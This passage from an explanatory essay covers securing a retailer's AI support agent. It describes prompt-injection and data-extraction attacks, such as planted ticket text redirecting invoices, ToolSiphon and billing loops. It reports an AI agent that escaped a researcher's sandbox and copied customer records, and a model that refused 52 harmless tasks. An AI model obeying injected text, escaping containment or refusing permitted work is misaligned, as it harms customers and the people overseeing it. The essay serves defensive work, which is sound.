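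At the lower value of λ, the software sometimes chose a short route through a dangerous tool, then withheld that tool because authorization was missing. Half the tasks that needed an authorized risky action failed for this reason.

On the 80 harder tasks, 25% of injections succeeded against each of seven real models without risk gating, and none succeeded with it. The 25% reflects the test's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks had a dangerous shortcut. The researchers also forced the models to choose a tool where the service allowed it, so the figure is a poor measure of how often a model would resist an injection.

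The protection depends on where the authorization facts come from. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge them, the attack success rate returned to 25%. Even genuine facts can make a tool available when it is risky to use. In the benchmark, reading an email marks the recipient as confirmed, based on verified metadata and not on the email's text. The sending tool can therefore become available soon after the agent reads a stranger's message, and the method does not check what the agent then sends.

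It also assumes that the user's goal is honest, which the retailer can't assume in a public chat. A simpler version would sort conversations into a few types, such as deliveries, billing and returns, and give each type a fixed set of tools. An attacker could still claim to want a return, so the refund tool would need its own checks.

### Permissions that are safe singly but not together

Suppose the retailer's agent can email invoices, but only to the email address on the customer's account. It can also update that address, because customers often ask for this. Each permission is reasonable alone, but with both, text planted in a ticket could make the agent change Ana's address and then send her four invoices to a stranger, without breaking the rule on either tool.

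*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) named the combination that makes such thefts possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid having all three together. He does not consider products that try to detect injections a substitute, because a filter that catches 95% of attacks would still fail by the standards of web security.

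Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea by limiting an agent to two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's, which matters in customer service because a fraudulent refund does harm without leaking any data.

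Meta also allows an agent to change its combination partway through a session. For example, the agent could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private records.

Read literally, the rule would require a person in nearly every support chat, since the customer's message is untrusted, the records are private and the reply goes outside the company. That seems too strict. If Ana wrote all the text and the agent can read only Ana's data, a reply to Ana doesn't expose data to a stranger. The danger arises when the agent reads one person's text while it has access to another person's data, such as product reviews while it has access to Ana's invoices. Changes such as refunds still need their own checks, because Ana may be dishonest.

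### Combinations across several agents

A dangerous combination of permissions can remain even when the permissions are split between agents, because one agent may influence another. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to look for these cases before the agents run.

The analysis starts with a tree of the company's divisions, departments and resources. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is the whole company, D is 0 and the distance is 1/2. Each level further down divides the distance by four. A multiplier between 1 and 2 then increases the distance for sensitive resources.

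The analysis draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if they can exchange messages. It keeps only links where the resources involved are far enough apart to reach a threshold set by the company. It then flags three problems:

- An agent's permissions, together with those of agents it can influence, span too great a distance.
- A link exists that nobody has approved.
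- Linked agents have a dangerous combination of roles, such as one influencing the agent that approves its requests.

Parisel applies this to ten fictional agents. One requests the release of a resource and writes evidence to a queue. Another reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the request. Each stays within its own limit, but the analysis flags the pair because the first can influence the decision on its own request. The retailer would have the same problem if its support agent summarised tickets for a second agent that approved refunds. A customer's text could mislead the first agent, whose summary could then mislead the second.

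However, the threshold might exclude this case. In Parisel's example, the analysis drops a link within one department because it scores about 0.014, below the threshold of 0.219. The retailer's support and refund agents are probably in the same department too.

The method also does not account for the order of events, and it treats reading a record and deleting it as equally distant from everything else. Someone has to supply an accurate map of the company's resources and approval rights. Parisel gives a worked example but no field test, so nobody knows how many of the method's warnings would be useful in a real company.

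### Separating reading from acting

A more thorough way to break up the combination is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. The basic design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) developed this into a complete system. Suppose Ana asks for an emailed summary of her latest ticket:

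1. The privileged model sees her request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that fetches the ticket, summarises it and emails the summary to her.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and returns a summary.
4. The software passes the summary to the email tool without showing it to the privileged model.

Instructions hidden in the ticket might distort the summary, but they can't add a refund, because the program has no step for one.

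An attacker could still corrupt data that the program uses. If Ana asked the agent to send the summary to an address mentioned in the ticket, the attacker could supply a different address. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL guards against this by labelling each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A policy checks the labels before a tool runs. At the retailer, a policy could block any email containing Ana's data if the address came from a ticket.

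Nikolaou and colleagues add a checker that examines the whole program before any tool runs. The retailer could require, for example, that every path to a refund first passes through an eligibility check. If the checker finds a path that doesn't, it returns that path to the privileged model, which can then repair the program. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

Like Progent and MiniScope, these systems trust the user's request, so the retailer would still need credentials limited to the verified customer.

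### What the labels cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on 16 simulated banking tasks, three times each. With its label policies off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs using GPT-5.2 and 70.8% using MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model.

In return, the policies cut successful attacks from 5 of 622 completed attack runs to none of 588. Few attacks succeeded even without them because separating the models already defeats most attacks in this benchmark, about two thirds of which require an action that the user's task would never include. Real attackers could concentrate on the remaining third, so the benchmark probably understates the value of labels.

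Labels can block legitimate work because a model mixes everything it reads. If each output inherits the labels of everything in the context, every value soon has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion."

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that lets the privileged model approve specific uses of untrusted data before seeing any of it. If a user asks to pay a friend whose bank details are on a website, the model can approve using those details for the payment. Randori completed 75.0% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5, but these figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way because there were few tasks.

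Across three models, only 2 of Randori's 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels can't prevent this if the user has already told the agent to trust the source. A support agent would have the same problem whenever somebody told it to do whatever a ticket requested.

The researchers also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL updates a label when a program changes a value, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. The researchers used a computer-checked proof to show that the software Randori runs on handles labels correctly.

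*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the separation differently, by letting the component that reads untrusted text still use tools but having its labels restrict which calls it can make afterwards. The drop in completed tasks was similar. Garby and colleagues report that a version of this design completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without label policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

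For the retailer, a simpler form of tracking may be enough. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes software that stores the identifier of every record the agent has read. Before the agent sends a message, the software identifies the recipient and checks the message against those records. This check can detect paraphrases as well as copies. If an agent had read both Ana's and Ben's records, it could stop a message to Ana that described Ben's order.

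### Separation between cooperating agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each agent individually is not enough. For example, an orchestrator might copy text from a database into its instructions to an email agent. The email agent trusts those instructions, so an attack hidden in the database can add a step to that agent's plan.

One proposed defense, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

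| Model | Successful attacks, no protection | Successful attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no protection | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

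The completion figures come from runs without attacks. For Fable 5, they exclude 52 of the 97 tasks, which the model refused even though they were harmless.

The models that benefited most also lost most of their ability to do the work. The strongest models lost less, but they already resisted nearly all of these attacks. Separation could still help them, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

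The drop in completion rate also depends on the type of work. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's completion rate fell only from 87.5% to 79.5%, while Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.9%. All the tests ran with label policies off, so a company that turned them on might see larger drops.

Most tasks failed because the privileged model had to write the plan before seeing any data. If Ana asks why she paid twice, the agent may need to read her invoices before it can tell whether to look at an order or a ticket. Answering a question about a delivery takes the same steps every time, so the retailer's developers can write that plan themselves.

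### Links, images and outgoing addresses

Links can carry stolen data in their web addresses, as image requests did in ForcedLeak, but someone has to click the link. Willison notes that vendors usually respond to a reported attack by closing the route the data took, as Salesforce did with Agentforce.

A company can restrict these routes in advance. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant is allowed to open web addresses returned by a trusted source, but not ones it constructed itself. The retailer could apply the same rule to links in replies by having its server create each parcel-tracking link. The chat window could also block all outside images.

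The email tool's code should look up the customer's verified address rather than accept an address from the model. A change to the verified address should take effect only after the customer confirms it outside the chat. These two measures would prevent the invoice theft described earlier, even if the agent had both tools.

### Whether people notice a bad request

Human approval is the usual fallback when an agent needs a dangerous combination of permissions. A clerk, rather than the person in the chat, should approve a large refund.

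People often approve without checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents that work with users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users chose this setting to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a prompt might show a short command but not what it would do to the user's files. Because these are reports of problems, they don't show how often reviewers stop a harmful action.

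*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that users who repeatedly approve an agent's actions may do so out of habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working rather than growing trust. It recommends that approval prompts show whether the user can reverse an action. Support clerks may behave differently from programmers, but they also work under time pressure.

The number of approval requests therefore matters. If the retailer's agent handles 1,000 chats a day and makes three tool calls in each, a clerk who had to approve every call would face 3,000 requests a day. Requiring approval only for refunds above $100 might reduce that to 20.

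A hijacked agent that writes its own approval requests can make a fraudulent refund sound routine. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes tying the approval to the action's exact effect. At the retailer, ordinary code would display the actual order, amount and destination, and the approval would be valid only for those values.

Even an accurate description of one action may not tell an approver enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approval prompts should show the combined consequence of a series of actions. A clerk might approve a $60 refund shown alone, but would have reason to refuse it if the screen also showed another $60 refund on the same order an hour earlier.

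### The cost in usefulness

Narrow tools make an agent less flexible. If Ana asks which of her orders she paid for with an old card, a general query tool could probably find out, but a tool that returns only delivery dates can't. Developers have to build a tool for each new kind of question, and until they do, the agent must pass customers who ask it to staff. The results for CaMeL show that restrictions can prevent a lot of legitimate work when tasks are varied.

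Customer service is less varied than general office work, though, and many requests are about the same few things. The retailer can start with tools for the most common questions, record which ones the agent can't answer, and add tools where demand justifies the effort. A shorter list also costs less to run. In Iyer and Babu's simulation, tool descriptions took up about 29,900 tokens per task when all 100 tools were available and 1,350 with risk gating.

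The retailer can also be stricter about some tools than others. A broad search tool that can read only Ana's 11 records is far less dangerous than one that can read every customer's. The retailer could reasonably offer the limited version for unusual questions, while keeping narrow tools for sending messages, changing account details and issuing refunds. It would accept more risk that the agent reads planted text or combines Ana's records in a revealing way.

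## Limiting and monitoring the volume of calls

Checks on individual calls can't stop someone who copies data a little at a time. Suppose a clerk at the retailer and the agent that assists the clerk are both allowed to open any customer's profile. Each lookup passes the check, but 200,000 of them copy the whole customer list. Bulk copying is also possible if an old back end can't filter by customer, or if every customer is allowed to search a valuable collection, such as the retailer's repair guides.

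### Copying a data source through ordinary questions

In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a data source an outsider could copy in this way. In their attack, ToolSiphon, the attacker asks an agent ordinary-looking questions and assembles records from the answers. The attacker knows roughly what the target tool does but sees only the agent's replies, not its instructions, tool calls or tool results.

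In the main tests, the agent had ten tools, and the attacker could ask 200 questions to recover the 200 records behind one of them. The researchers tried three kinds of tool: one that finds documents with a similar meaning, one that looks up database records, and a search engine. The six collections included medical consultations, marketing emails and statutes, but no customer accounts.

ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of the records on average, or about 149 of 200, when the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools. Without those descriptions, it recovered 66.3%. The best of six comparison methods, adapted from an attack on document-retrieval systems, recovered 47.0% and found few new records after its first 50 to 70 questions.

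Honest use can also retrieve a large share of the records. On the medical collection, 200 expert-level medical questions recovered 41% of the records and 1,000 recovered 53%, while ToolSiphon's 200 questions recovered 82%. Counting questions would therefore make an honest user who asks 1,000 look more suspicious than an attacker who asks 200. Counting the different records each user has received should work better.

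The defences that the researchers tried neither limited nor monitored the volume of calls. A filter for words such as "copy" and "repeat" reduced recovery of the medical collection only from 82% to 77%. An instruction to reject attempts at extraction reduced it to 58%. A model that judged the intent of each question also helped but could not stop the attack, because the purpose becomes clear only over many questions. Zang and colleagues conclude that defences need to account for what a user has learned in total.

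In a further test, the back end gave each account one of three membership levels. ToolSiphon recovered no records above the attacker's level, but it recovered an average of 68.6% of the records that level allowed. Permissions set the maximum an attacker can take, and limits on call volume can only slow the attacker down within that maximum.

### What each limit stops

| Limit | What it stops | What gets past it |
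|---|---|---|
| Calls per request | One message that starts hundreds of lookups | Further messages, or one call that returns a long list |
| Depth of chained calls | Following links through the graph of records | Many short chains |
| Records per conversation | Long lists and long conversations | New conversations |
| Records per account per day | Repeated conversations | More accounts |
| Records for the whole company per day | Fast copying, however many accounts take part | Slow copying |

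Many agent frameworks already have the first limit. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, notes that frameworks stop the agent's loop with an error once it reaches the maximum number of calls. To limit data theft, though, the retailer should count records as well as calls.

A limit on each conversation can look much stricter than it is. Suppose the retailer's agent still uses the old service account, and each conversation may read at most 20 records. An attacker with 10 accounts who holds 50 conversations a day from each can read 20 × 50 × 10 = 10,000 records a day. If no records repeat, the attacker can read all 200,000 profiles in 20 days.

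Adding a limit of 100 records per account per day cuts this to 1,000 records a day, and the copying then takes 200 days. But an attacker who opens 100 accounts can again finish in 20 days. How much the account limit helps depends on how hard it is to open an account, and many shops ask only for an email address.

A company-wide limit doesn't have this weakness. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 chats a day with honest customers and reads four records in each, for a total of 4,000. A limit of 6,000 records a day leaves 2,000 for the attacker, who needs 100 days regardless of the number of accounts.

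A company-wide limit also hurts honest customers. If late deliveries double the number of chats to 2,000, the agent reaches the limit after 1,500 and can't look anything up for the other 500. An attacker could also use up the allowance early each morning, which would speed up the theft and shut out everyone else. I would therefore use the company-wide figure to alert staff and slow down the heaviest accounts, and reserve a complete stop for a much higher number.

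These calculations apply only if one account can reach other customers' records. If each call carries the customer's own permissions, 10 typical accounts can reach 110 records, however many conversations they are used for. The retailer can also count how many different customers' records each conversation has accessed. In Ana's chat the count should be one, so access to a second customer's records is a much clearer warning than access to a twentieth record.

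### Loops that run up a bill

Limits on calls also protect the company's budget. The model processes the whole context each time it runs, so the company pays for an early tool result again on every later call. If the context starts with *P* tokens and each result adds *T*, then *N* model calls process *NP* + *TN*(*N* − 1)/2 input tokens, ignoring the model's output. With *P* = 2,000 and *T* = 500, four calls process 11,000 tokens and 40 calls process 470,000, about 43 times as many. The cost may rise less steeply, because providers often charge less for text they have recently processed.

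In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls the results of a tool that an agent already uses. Over the worst session, the model processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as in its first call. Among sessions with known prices, attacks cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025. A thousand average attacks would cost $820, which a large retailer could absorb but would want to know about.

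Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered tools so that agents made long series of calls but still usually completed the task correctly. In the most extreme case, average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. Other work on the same machines ran at about half its normal speed. Models that reviewed the agents' behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of these attacks, probably because they checked for harmful content and the attacks contained none.

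These multiples come from controlled tests and aren't comparable, because the two studies measure different things. *Clawdrain* (2026) found an increase of only six to seven times in a more realistic installation of the agent OpenClaw, according to Zhang and colleagues. The attacker in these studies also controlled a tool or an add-on, which the threat model here excludes. But the retailer's agent might rely on an outside service, such as a courier's tracking system, and an ordinary bug that always indicates another page of results could cause the same kind of loop.

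Zhang and colleagues propose four limits, on the size of the context, its growth between calls, the number and depth of tool calls, and spending. Together, the limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of three levels of strictness. The growth limit, which was usually triggered first, interrupted only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs at the middle level.

The depth limit was far more disruptive. At the same level, it allowed five consecutive rounds of tool calls, which cut off all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. Applying it only when the context was growing suspiciously removed those interruptions. In another test, a fixed spending limit of $0.10 also stopped nine of 24 long tasks, each with nine of its ten steps done. Most delivery questions need only a few calls, so the retailer could set low limits for those and higher ones for billing disputes.

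A company can't assume that its tools come with such limits. The researchers read the full code of 95 public repositories for Model Context Protocol tools. Of these, 17 had at least one of the four safeguards, one had a limit on cost, and none had all four. The maintainers of a software development kit for the protocol replied that the application is responsible for controlling what returns to the model.

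### What the log has to connect

To count records per customer or investigate a theft, the retailer needs a log that connects what the agent read with what it did.

| Item | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|
| Message | Which text the agent had read, including tickets and reviews |
| Session | Which conversation the call belonged to |
| Customer | Whom the agent was serving, and how that person proved it |
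| Credential | Whose permissions the call used, and their scope |
| Call | The tool, its argument values and the decision to allow or deny it |
| Result | Which records and fields came back, and where they went next |

Suppose a customer reports that a stranger has his invoice. An investigator can search the logged results for the invoice number and find the call that returned it, the session, and the ticket the agent read just before. If the systems' logs didn't share identifiers, the investigator couldn't match the billing system's entry to a conversation. The log should store record identifiers and field names instead of full contents, because a log of full contents would be a second copy of the customer database that someone could steal.

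### Two thefts in the logs

Two recent cases illustrate what investigators have to work with. Neither involved a hijacked customer-service agent.

In July 2026, Microsoft described thefts from companies' Salesforce systems over the previous year. Some attackers telephoned employees and persuaded them to authorise a malicious application. Others took over connections belonging to trusted suppliers: Drift in August 2025, Gainsight that November and Klue in June 2026. The applications had valid permissions, so their queries often looked like normal use, and checks for suspicious logins showed little.

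Microsoft responded by collecting more detail about each connected application, including its identity, permissions, user, session, network address and queries. Its software can then raise an alert when an application connects from a new address or reads a type of record it has never used before. Microsoft sells this software and gives no detection rates. Comparing current activity with past activity should also suit a support agent, because its work is fairly repetitive. But an attacker who takes only the usual kinds of record, at the usual pace, would still look normal.

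Even good evidence can be misleading. For example, Microsoft later removed network addresses from its list of warning signs after learning that two of them belonged to a researcher.

The other case concerns WorkOS, which makes login software for businesses. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system on 30 October, and the company traced a surge in CRM queries to an internal sales tool. A security researcher's AI agent had escaped its test environment, found the tool exposed to the internet with a predictable credential, and copied business contacts, account histories and summaries of customer conversations in bulk.

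The surge revealed the theft, but the bulk copying was over by the time the employee noticed. The agent had first gained access on 25 October. The tool had no rate limits, which WorkOS lists among the causes. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that the company is now adding alerts for unusual access patterns.

Monitoring the volume of calls can miss a patient thief, but it forces the thief to work slowly, which gives the retailer time to notice other signs of the theft. If the retailer's agent normally reads 4,000 records a day, an extra 10,000 would be obvious, but an extra 200 is only 5% more and could pass for normal variation. At 200 a day, copying 200,000 profiles would take 1,000 days.

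### False alarms

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one chat in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of honest chats. With 1,000 chats a day, staff would receive about ten false alarms daily and one real alarm roughly every ten days, so about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The same detector would look excellent on a test set where half the cases are attacks, because about 99% of its alarms would be correct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that such test sets are common. Attacks or other anomalies made up about 50% of the test cases for one detector and 16.5% to 59.0% for another.

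Real false-alarm rates can also be much higher than 1%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general monitoring rules caught about 70% of attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At the retailer, that false-alarm rate would produce 293 alarms a day.

Filters for injected instructions vary even more. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested several on harmless tool results from tau-bench, the simulated shop. ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of them, but only 1.2% of ordinary emails. Others flagged none, which is weak evidence on its own that they work, because a filter that never flags anything would score the same. The retailer should test any filter on both harmless and hostile examples of its own tool results.

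### Decoy records

A decoy record is a fake customer record that no legitimate request should access, so any attempt to read it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists dummy database records as one of four established kinds of digital bait, along with fake accounts, files and credentials.

Decoy profiles can catch an attacker who copies records slowly. If one profile in 1,000 is a decoy, an attacker who reads *n* profiles at random has a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ of reading at least one decoy, which is 63% after 1,000 profiles and 95% after about 3,000. At 200 profiles a day, the attacker would probably trigger an alarm within the first week, and almost certainly long before copying the whole customer list. Decoys do little against an attacker who wants one particular person's records.

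A decoy customer record that has the same name and postcode as a real customer's would cause false alarms and make lookups ambiguous. Analysts who export the whole database will read every decoy, so the alarm has to exclude those exports.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design that keeps real credentials in the software that runs the tools and puts only fake ones in the model's context as bait. A fake credential in the agent's output reveals a leak without giving the attacker anything useful. The design also keeps a running estimate of how much has leaked over a conversation, so it can respond to small disclosures that add up.

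In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether bait prevents theft or only detects it. Small language models acted as the attackers and tried to export records from a simulated API.

| Defence | Successful exports | Attackers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| None: the API leaked a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

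All of the prevention came from removing the real key, and the bait only helped detect attacks. The bait's placement also mattered. In an earlier trial, the attacking model ignored decoys placed elsewhere and went straight to the real key. The tests used small models and a single artificial target, so a stronger attacker might avoid bait more often.

In another run, a legitimate agent used a decoy key it had found instead of the correct key it had been given, and the system cut it off. A decoy alarm is therefore strong evidence of a problem but not proof of an attack.

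### Cutting off access

Ghifiardi's system blocked any client that took the bait for 15 minutes, which is sensible when the alarm may be wrong. In a separate test, it refused an attacker's valid key within about 0.3 seconds of the attacker logging in to a decoy server. In the same test, another client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single measurement, but it shows that the system can cut off one client without disrupting the others.

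The retailer can do this only if each session has its own credentials. Revoking a shared service account would stop the agent for every customer, so staff might hesitate while records were leaking. Revoking Ana's session credentials affects only Ana, who can continue with a clerk. The retailer must also cancel any tokens the server obtained from her login and block it from requesting new ones for that session.

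Automatic revocation also lets attackers disrupt customers' chats. Text planted in a popular product review could make the agent request a decoy record whenever a customer asks about the product. Each customer's own permissions would block the request, but the attempt would set off the alarm and end the chat. If the agent requests the same decoy in several sessions, staff should look for planted text that it read in all of them and remove it, because revoking credentials one customer at a time would leave that text in place.
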